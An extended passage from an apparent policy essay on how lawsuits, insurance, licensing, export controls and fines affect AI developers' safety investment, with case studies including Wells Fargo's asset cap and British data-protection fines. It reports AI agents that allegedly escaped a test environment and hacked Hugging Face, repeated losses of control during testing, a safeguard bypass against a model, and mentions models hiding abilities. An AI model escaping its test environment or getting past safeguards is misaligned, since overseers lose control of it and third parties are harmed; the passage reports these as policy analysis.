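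Meta, which was not a defendant in the Garcia or Raine cases, provides a rough comparison. In August 2025, after Reuters had exposed its lax internal rules, it began training its chatbots to avoid talking with teenagers about self-harm, and in October it announced parental controls. Publicity and official attention were apparently enough to produce similar safeguards at Meta, so it is hard to credit the lawsuits alone for what OpenAI and Character.AI did.

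The Garcia case added to the publicity, and a ruling in it gave other developers a reason to examine their own designs. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the Character.AI app as a product, at least for claims about its design. A year earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had written that courts usually did not treat software as a product. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several related cases, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

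State officials then brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General called it the first suit of its kind by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Florida also wants a court order on data from children under 13. Suing Altman personally may draw more of his attention than suing only the company would. OpenAI responded that it continuously updates ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide users toward real-world help.

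Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share counsel and long identical passages, and that many of the accusations echo claims Meta had settled in August. Such coordination lowers the cost of bringing a case and makes the case harder to ignore. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, brought three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

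The 2026 suits cannot have caused the safeguards in the table, which were already in place or on their way, but they can affect the quality of those safeguards. A firm that has parental controls must now defend how well they work, and a control that few parents turn on makes a poor defence. The suits still concentrate on harms that are visible to a family or a jury, so they encourage product safeguards but put little pressure on firms to test models that no customer has used.

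### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, challenges how the company tests its models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them, that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

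California's legal theory avoids several obstacles that private plaintiffs face. The state argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, in violation of its Unfair Competition Law, and that the testing is a public nuisance. The state does not need an injured client who can trace a loss to a particular model, and no user contract blocks its claims. The case still depends on documents, and California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, treats this alleged obstruction as central to the case. If the allegation is true, legal staff were absorbing some of the pressure that should have reached the people who run the tests.

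*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state also wants restitution and $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications about pelvic mesh as violations. If a court counted OpenAI's statements promising safety in the same way, the company could owe far more for those statements than for the losses of control.

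That would reward accurate promises, but OpenAI could make its promises accurate either by improving its tests or by promising less. The claim that OpenAI broke its internal policies creates a similar choice, because OpenAI could either follow its policies more closely or make them vaguer and so harder to break. The court order is the part of the suit most likely to produce safety capacity, because OpenAI could not meet a well-drafted order by rewording its promises or policies. Making OpenAI surrender profits would also matter if a court could work out which profits came from risky testing, but that would be hard for models OpenAI had not yet sold.

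OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report since the incident, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

All these steps came before the California suit, and so did a larger one. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit cannot have caused any of these changes, though fear of being sued might have. Earlier that month, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state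 AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported, and officials commonly send such letters when they may sue. But OpenAI may also have acted because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, or because its own systems had plainly failed. The clearest evidence of the suit's effect would be a change that OpenAI had resisted and a judge then ordered.

### Can frontier developers pay?

Writers on AI liability disagree about whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award against them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, assumes they are. He compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. Few companies could pay for damage on Katrina's scale, and none could cover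 the cost of the pandemic.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines a smaller loss of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay, but many AI startups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have raised it from investors, though Trout admits that nobody knows how investors would react to a liability of that size.

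His financial figures date from mid-2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Both have grown a great deal since, and a company that can sell shares to the public has another way to raise money. Anthropic has also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and it stayed in business. A $20 billion award would probably worry the leading developers now without bankrupting them. This does not answer Friedman's argument, which concerns catastrophes with damages at least six times larger than that.

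Whether a developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on how much harm the accident causes. The leading firms can pay for an ordinary product failure or even a large cyberattack, so damages should influence their safety budgets if victims can prove their case. Nobody can pay for a pandemic, so a frontier developer has no financial reason to treat a $5 trillion disaster as worse than a $500 billion one.

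Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, expected the main problem to be that firms can't pay damages, but concluded that it wasn't. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals, and overconfident founders matter more. A guess about two people isn't much evidence, but it fits the result in the last section that a developer which underestimates its risk spends too little on safety even when it can pay damages in full.

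Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay any damages that the responsible firm cannot, which would give them a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools. The responsible firm would normally have to exhaust its own money first, so that it cannot simply rely on its rivals. Each other firm's share of the remainder would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Because those inputs mostly measure a developer's size, a firm could not lower its share by testing more carefully. The incentive to invest in safety would have to come from pressure among rivals, who may lack the access and trust needed to inspect one another.

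### When insurers make their clients safer

Trout asks whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the drop in care among clients once they are covered. An insurer can charge careful clients less, make clients bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover those who ignore its standards, and pay for safety research. Insurers have done all these things in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking and concealment.

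Anaesthesia is one field where liability insurance led to safer practice. In the 1980s the insurer owned by Harvard's teaching hospitals found that anaesthetists accounted for an outsized share of its claim costs. The hospitals studied the accidents and adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery, which the rest of the profession soon copied. It helped that the insurer had detailed claims data, that the hospitals shared its losses, and that inspectors could see whether monitoring had improved.

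Insurers of frontier AI have few past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and the technology changes faster than claims arrive. Trout thinks insurance would be most useful for catastrophic accidents that injure people other than customers, because developers already lose sales when a product fails its buyers. He would require a few major developers to buy cover for these accidents, preferably from a specialised mutual, an insurer that its clients own together. As a monopoly, the mutual would have no need to win business with lax terms, and it could justify paying for research because no rival insurer would share the benefit. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would only be insuring itself.

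Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025, such as those caused by a chatbot giving false information. Those policies had mostly been written without AI in mind, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the client's favour. But standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays for any one error, so the largest AI risks are mostly uninsured.

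Insurers have since begun to exclude smaller ones too. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk's exclusions are optional, so their availability does not show how many clients have lost cover. Some specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI.

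Excluding AI accidents from insurance coverage can still affect safety. A deployer with enough assets then pays for its own AI accidents, so it has more reason to check the system, demand a guarantee from the developer, or not use the system at all. The insurer provides no inspection or advice, so any safety improvement is up to the deployer. If the deployer has few assets, the exclusion mainly moves the loss to its victims.

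### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on regulation, using tort law (the law of civil claims for injury) until regulation exists and to supplement it afterwards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) would put liability first and use other rules where it fails. They agree on many of tort law's weaknesses but disagree about whether legislation can fix them.

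Weil's main proposal addresses catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would charge developers for the risk of such a catastrophe whenever a smaller accident revealed it, while the developers still had money to pay. Suppose an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the court also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and each plaintiff would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

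Weil acknowledges that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm. The multiple here is 200, but the United States Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. An award of nine times the harm would be $90 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil needs. A legislature can drop the malice requirement, but it cannot override the Court's due process limit.

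The $2 billion figure also assumes that a smaller accident will certainly happen and reach court. If only one such deployment in four led to a successful suit, the award would have to be $8 billion to have the same effect on the developer's budget, and inability to pay would again be a problem. Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers can't expect smaller accidents as warnings before a catastrophe. The July intrusion shows that warnings do occur, but it led a state to seek a court order, and nobody has been made to pay for what the agents might have done.

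His argument that liability keeps rewarding improvement is strongest for research, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and a regulator cannot require precautions that nobody has found. Weil says that only strict liability rewards the search for such precautions, because a firm can satisfy a negligence standard by following established practices. Van der Merwe and colleagues see some incentive under negligence too, since a firm that falls behind industry standards may lose in court even if it obeys every regulation. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since defended negligence as the main basis of AI liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Even strict liability does not reward a firm for the benefit its research brings to other firms. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone cannot solve problems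 of this kind, and he would add prizes and subsidies.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that under liability alone, the firms that release the most will be those that underestimate their risks the most. Weil would address this by requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could get neither insurance nor enough capital from investors could not deploy its model. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, and it resembles a licence issued by a private company. The two positions are therefore closer than the titles of the articles suggest. The regulation-first view seems sounder for catastrophes, where damages would be paid too late or not at all, and Weil's for the many smaller harms that a regulator would never foresee.

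Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government oversees. In exchange, they would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This would reward developers for meeting whatever standard the certifier checks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection reduces the incentive to exceed the standard and could freeze safety practice while the field is still young. For example, a certified developer that discovered a new way for criminals to misuse its model would have little financial reason to prevent that misuse until the standard covered it.

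## How licences and release approvals make firms build capacity first

Under Ball's plan, a developer without a certificate can still sell its model but risks being held liable in court. Under a licensing system, it cannot sell the model until an official approves it, so it has to build whatever the official requires before it earns anything from the model.

### What a firm buys to get permission

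Suppose a regulator reviews each new model before release, and a developer expects its next model to earn $10 million a day. If the model fails, the developer must wait 30 days before trying again and loses $300 million in sales. Hiring a stronger evaluation team for $20 million would raise the chance of passing the first time from 60 to 80 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by $60 million, so the developer hires the team. It would do so even if it thought the model was harmless or had too little money to pay damages. Some customers would wait for the model, so the actual loss would be smaller. But a frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months, and a 30-day delay would take up much of that time.

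The same calculation justifies any other spending that raises the chance of passing by as much. If the examiner reruns tests and questions the people who ran them, the developer needs staff who can test. But if nobody outside the agency knows what the standard is, spending $20 million on former officials who can argue the developer's case may raise the chance of passing more than spending it on testing.

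Precise rules attract lobbying too. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, argues that once Congress sets a threshold, firms lobby to change it, keep it or get around it. Its examples come from banking, where lawmakers rarely update the asset sizes at which rules apply. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would probably go out of date faster.

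Such limits exist partly because a review costs a small firm as much as a large one. A $20 million review takes 0.2 percent of annual revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. Exempting small developers solves this but gives them a reason to stay under the limit, and American banks cluster just below the sizes at which stricter rules start. Size can also be a poor guide to danger. The think tank points out that the three American banks that failed in March 2023 were all well below the relevant limits.

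Approval alone was not enough in the earlier model by Guerreiro and colleagues, and Weil objects that approval has less influence on a firm once it has been granted. His objection is weaker for a firm that needs permission often. An authority may license a nuclear plant once in decades, but frontier developers release several models a year, and a regulator could ask for more each time if its staff knew what to ask for.

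### The Wells Fargo asset cap

Wells Fargo is the best-documented case of a large firm that had to repair its internal controls before it could expand. Its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and further scandals followed in its car and mortgage businesses. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could carry on its existing business, so the order worked like a licensing requirement that applied only to growth.

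The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit two plans, one for how its board would supervise managers and one for managing compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from faulty processes, people or systems). The bank had to test its controls, give its risk staff enough expertise and authority, and let them report to the board independently of the businesses they checked. The cap on the bank's assets would end once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had carried them out, and an outside expert had reviewed the result to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. A second outside review would check whether the improvements lasted. The order did not specify staff numbers or a budget.

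American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that the bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts on the night of the announcement that it might satisfy the Federal Reserve within months, by 30 September 2018. The bank later moved its forecast to early 2019, then to the end of 2019, and stopped making forecasts after Sloan resigned. The Federal Reserve removed the cap on 30 May 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, and ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

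Charles Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive since October 2019, told the Senate in *Testimony of Charles W. Scharf* (2023) that the bank had added close to 10,000 people in risk and control groups and had spent about $2 billion more on those areas in 2022 than in 2018. Wells Fargo's *2024 Annual Report* also gives about 10,000 people, and puts the extra spending in 2024 at about $2.5 billion, nearly 5 percent of the bank's total expenses. The bank's total workforce fell from 272,000 to 218,000 between 2019 and 2024, so it was adding these people while cutting jobs elsewhere.

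The cap cost Wells Fargo at least twice as much as the extra spending on controls. Levitt (2025), in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, estimated the profits the bank lost by not growing like its main competitors, which works out to about $5 billion a year. The bank therefore had a strong financial reason to finish the controls sooner, and a shortage of money is unlikely to have delayed it.

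The delay was partly because the bank had to check thousands of procedures for gaps. In one case Levitt describes, a manager looking into a customer's complaint found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet, because the bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed them quickly. Under Scharf, the executive responsible for each repair had to appear before an internal panel, which scored the work from 1 to 100 and sent it back if the score was too low.

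In the first year or so, the cap also seems to have made the work worse. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's Democratic staff that the committee did not adopt, draws on internal emails and regulators' meeting notes. The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's first plans as "materially incomplete" in May 2018 and found the revised ones incomplete in March 2019, although its staff had met the bank every week to explain what they wanted. The bank itself had asked for the September 2018 deadline. When it set an even earlier deadline for carrying out the plans, its own auditors warned that they would have no time to check whether the repairs worked.

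The emails show how lifting the cap could become a goal that competed with safety. In May 2018 an executive proposed one plan to cover the overlapping demands of three regulators. Sloan worried that this would give each of them a veto over the cap. In June he suggested asking for more time, partly to reduce the chance that the incoming chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, would recommend fundamental changes to the plans. In April 2019 Norton told colleagues she was hearing that "corners are being cut" for lack of time and staff.

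Spending that follows an examiner's test has this weakness, but the examiner can also catch it. The Federal Reserve could read a plan and reject it, so bad plans did not get the restriction on the bank lifted. The House staff found that the same regulators had sent the bank confidential letters about its weak controls for years before 2018, with little result. Those letters had not threatened the bank's revenue.

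The cap may not be the reason Wells Fargo added the 10,000 staff and spent the extra billions. Two other regulators had also ordered the bank to improve its controls, in 2016 and 2018, and the bank replaced its chief executive and most of its senior managers. There is no bank with the same problems but without a cap to compare it with. The cap may explain why the spending continued for so long, since it was the penalty that kept costing the bank money every quarter.

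The figures also do not show how good the new controls were. American regulators fined the bank $250 million in 2021 over continuing problems in its mortgage business. In December 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement, although Scharf said most of the matters it covered were several years old. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the Federal Reserve cites a new enforcement action by another regulator in September 2024, after most of the hiring. In the bank's favour, regulators had closed ten orders against it between 2019 and March 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) assessed the controls itself as well as using the outside review. These judgments are better evidence than headcount, but they are still examiners' opinions. InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* mentions only one academic study of the cap, which measured lost deposits.

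The capacity may not last. After the cap ended, Scharf said the bank had been spending $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on fixing its regulatory problems and could now invest that money elsewhere, Banking Dive reported. Some of that spending can stop without harm, because a bank needs to map its procedures thoroughly only once. If the bank also cuts the staff who run the checks, its controls will weaken.

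How long the cap lasted also depended on the regulator. Levitt reports that the bank and the Federal Reserve took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. In *Wells shed its asset cap*, Campbell quotes the banking consultant Karen Petrou, who blames the supervisors for the cap lasting seven years. She argues that they should have increased the penalty if the bank was failing and lifted the cap if it had succeeded. She adds that regulators have a reason to keep such orders open, since they will be blamed for any scandal that follows their removal. Any licence that only a regulator can restore seems to carry this risk, though the House staff's evidence makes it hard to blame the Federal Reserve for the early years of the cap.

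The cap also hurt customers. Early in the pandemic, Wells Fargo said the cap would let it arrange only $10 billion of the government's emergency loans to small businesses, and the Federal Reserve had to loosen it for those loans.

An earlier restriction on the same bank worked within months. In 2016, regulators barred Wells Fargo from certain acquisitions because it had twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for closing the bank safely in a crisis. The bank then submitted a version that passed. It only had to rewrite a document, which takes far less time than the years needed to change how 200,000 people work.

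### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

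Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared people could get around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how much this mattered. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including weaker ones of its own and from competitors, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic also reports that the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion.

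On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's post describes what the company had added and what it promised.

| Measure | When |
|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers and engineers working on safeguards, moved from other teams | In the month before release |
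| A new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases | During the suspension |
| A programme through which outside researchers can report ways around the safeguards | Announced on 30 June |
| A team to watch the main reporting channels day and night | Being set up on 30 June |
| A common scale for how serious a bypass is, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | In progress on 30 June |
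| Early government access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | Promised, building on earlier work |
| Fast warning to the government about serious bypasses and misuse | Promised |
| Teams and computing power for joint security research | Promised |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | Promised |

The reported letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was shorter. According to DW, Anthropic committed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

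The licence requirement clearly caused some of this. Anthropic built the classifier in less than three weeks to respond to the report that led to the order. The largest increase in staff came before the order, so the order did not cause it. However, Anthropic had been working with the government on AI security for weeks before the release and may have expected scrutiny. Some of the promises extend cooperation that was already nearly two years old.

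The order's effect on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. If the company is right that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, users are having harmless requests blocked by a control that mainly satisfied the examiner. The monitoring team and the reporting programme look more valuable, because they could catch a bypass that nobody has found yet. By excluding non-citizen staff, the order may also have kept some of the people who could improve the safeguards away from the model.

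Critics charged that the order was political pressure on Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration, which suggests a political dispute more than a safety review. The order also covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says other models could do the same things. But the department lifted the restriction soon after Anthropic fixed the reported problem, and the government also put limits on a competitor. The public evidence does not establish the government's motive. Firms' beliefs about the motive affect safety budgets almost as much as the motive itself, because a developer that expects such decisions to be political will spend more on political relations.

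The episode resembled the living will more than the asset cap, and it was much shorter than Wells Fargo's seven years. Anthropic had one reported fault to fix, in software that it controlled. The department did not ask for proof that the company's risk management worked as a whole, and no outside reviewer had to confirm that the improvements would last.

Neither case strictly shows a firm building capacity before it sells, since Wells Fargo never stopped trading and Fable 5 had already been on the market for three days. Rules that take effect after a launch also disrupt users' work in ways that an earlier review would avoid. Customers had started to rely on Fable 5, and the people who lost Mythos 5 were using it to defend computer systems.

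### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was closer to approval before release. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company complained that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A partial release like this resembles the limited test in the newer model by Guerreiro and colleagues, but it would teach the regulator something only if somebody collected the results and compared them with a standard.

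No licensing law backed the request. On 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice. When Axios reported OpenAI's complaint, Anthropic's two best models had been restricted for two weeks, so a developer in OpenAI's position could hardly treat a government request as optional. Lutnick himself used the language of licensing when he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables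 the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers that deal with the government may know part of what it wants, but a new developer, an insurer or a judge cannot look up the requirements.

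### Investing for a secret standard

Suppose developers know only that the regulator will demand safety spending of $10 million, $25 million or $40 million, each equally likely, and that they have one chance to pass. A large developer for which approval is worth $100 million does best to spend $40 million and be certain of passing. A small developer for which approval is worth only $40 million does best to spend $10 million and accept a two-in-three chance of failure. If the regulator had published a standard of $25 million, both would have met it. Secrecy therefore makes the large developer spend more and the small one less. Some people might welcome the first effect, but the second leaves small developers either out of the market or looking for a way around the rule.

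Developers usually get more than one chance, so a firm can save money by submitting something modest, seeing what the examiner rejects and adding only that. A regional director at one of Wells Fargo's regulators complained that the bank would often send in a "plan for a plan", even though it had received detailed guidance. A developer facing an unpublished standard would have a good reason to do the same. The regulator can discourage this by lengthening the delay that follows each failure.

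Some investments are useful whatever the standard turns out to be. Any examiner is likely to want competent evaluators, records of tests that others can repeat, and staff who can fix a fault within days. The June order also gave developers a reason to know who their users are. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept American customers and lost only part of its revenue. A system for checking users mostly reduces the cost of the next restriction, although it can also help a developer keep dangerous capabilities from people it has not vetted.

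Expensive work that takes years is harder to justify. A developer might spend two years learning how to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the examiner might never ask about it. It would be safer for the developer to spend the money on government relations, or to block so many requests that nobody finds an embarrassing bypass. Because Lutnick also has the right to change his mind, even a developer that has passed cannot tell which controls it has to keep.

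A good reason to keep the exact tests secret is that developers who know the questions can train a model to answer only those. But the regulator can still publish the subjects and the pass mark, as schools do for exams. It could also publish its reasons after each decision, with the dangerous details removed, so that other developers could fix the same fault before their own reviews. The law behind a regulator's powers can also be public, as it is for the European Commission's power to restrict models.

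Wells Fargo's competitors had a similar problem. They knew the penalty was severe but not exactly which repairs would have avoided it, because the details of such orders are confidential. According to Levitt, when an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive in October 2024 whether her bank was under a secret cap, she gave a vague answer, and the bank's shares fell 5 percent before she could deny it. Investors had clearly learned to fear the sanction. Nobody seems to have measured how much other banks spent on controls because of it.

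Anthropic has asked for rules written into law that apply equally to all frontier developers. It would benefit from them, since it already has the staff to meet them and a smaller competitor might not. Published rules would still help developers plan. A safety team takes months to hire and longer to become good, and a developer will start earlier if it knows what the team will have to demonstrate.

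## What fines buy, and why their trigger matters more than their size

A developer that loses its licence keeps losing money until it satisfies the regulator. A fine is a single payment that leaves the business running, so it affects safety mainly because developers want to avoid it. In the worked example, a fine for a missing document led the developer to produce the document but didn't improve safety, and a fine ten times larger had the same effect. The best data on real fines, from British data protection, suggest that size matters more than the example implies, but those data are harder to interpret than they look.

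### Data protection fines in Britain

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, gained the power to fine firms in 2010, at first up to £500,000. Koutroumpis and colleagues studied two later changes. In 2015 a reform let the ICO fine firms for serious breaches of the rules on electronic communications without proving that the breaches had caused substantial damage and distress. This made fines easier to impose but did not raise the maximum. The Data Protection Act 2018 then raised it to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. Together, the two changes seem to offer a clean way to compare the effect of making fines easier to impose with the effect of making them larger.

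The researchers used the ICO's activity logs to measure each industry's exposure to enforcement. From 5,783 cases between 2012 and mid-2018 that ended in some action against a business, they counted how many firms in each industry the ICO had acted against, and classed the top quarter of industries as highly exposed. Most of the actions were mild. In an average year the ICO issued about five fines and three enforcement notices (orders to do or stop something), agreed 11 improvement plans, and gave advice or asked for a single correction about 800 times. This count therefore mostly measures how often an industry comes to the ICO's attention. When the researchers gave more weight to fines and other severe actions, the estimated effects grew slightly.

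The outcome was the share of job postings that asked for cybersecurity skills. Compared with other industries in the same local job market, the share in exposed industries rose by 26 percent of its 2015 average in 2016–18, and by 52 percent in 2019–20. Among about 4,000 firms, the rises were 37 and 73 percent. The base was very low, so the 73 percent rise amounts to about one extra cybersecurity posting per thousand job postings. The table gives the estimated increase for different kinds of exposed firms, in extra cybersecurity postings per 10,000.

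| Firms | 2016–18 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Data-intensive | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| Less data-intensive | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Cash-rich | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Cash-poor | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Younger | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| Older | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Nearly all of the later increase came from data-intensive firms, which were already hiring people to store and analyse data before the reforms. The estimates for other firms are too small to distinguish from zero. This is encouraging, because firms with a lot of data have the most to protect. The difference between cash-rich and cash-poor firms is what we would expect if some firms were judgment-proof, since a firm that a £500,000 fine would ruin has little more to fear from a fine of £17.5 million. But cash-poor firms may also have been unable to afford the security staff they wanted.

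The changes also seem to have kept some firms out of the market. After the 2018 law, the yearly rate at which new firms entered exposed industries fell by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of about 12 percent. The rate at which firms closed had already risen by 0.9 points after the 2015 reform, from an average of about 7 percent. Some of the missing firms may have been careless firms that customers are better off without, but the study cannot show which. It also did not measure whether data breaches became rarer.

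### Why the higher ceiling cannot take all the credit

The 52 percent is measured from the level before either reform, so it includes any lasting effect of the first. Events from 2018 onward added at most 26 of those points, about as much as the earlier period had added.

Besides raising the maximum fine, the 2018 law put the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into effect in Britain, required firms to report personal data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours, and made many of them appoint a data protection officer. "Data privacy" and "information governance" were among the 87 skills that made a posting count as a cybersecurity job, so advertising for such an officer could raise the figure even if the new employee only kept records.

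The timing raises another doubt. These are the national shares of postings that asked for cybersecurity skills, before any statistical adjustment.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industries | 1.06% | 1.31% | 1.42% | 1.74% |
| Other industries | 1.32% | 1.48% | 1.42% | 1.45% |
| Difference in points | −0.26 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.29 |

Exposed industries gained 0.55 points relative to the others between 2015 and 2020, and more than half of that came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when many firms sent staff home to work and moved their business online. A share can also rise because a firm stops advertising other jobs. Koutroumpis and colleagues compared industries within the same area and year, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole area, but not of those that hit exposed industries harder.

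The earlier rise is also hard to attribute to the 2015 reform. The rules it covered deal largely with marketing calls, texts, emails and cookies, and a firm that fears a fine for nuisance calls has little reason to hire a network security specialist. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare. In the local job markets, exposed industries pulled clearly ahead only from 2017. Part of the 26 percent may therefore be an early response to the GDPR's larger fines and new duties.

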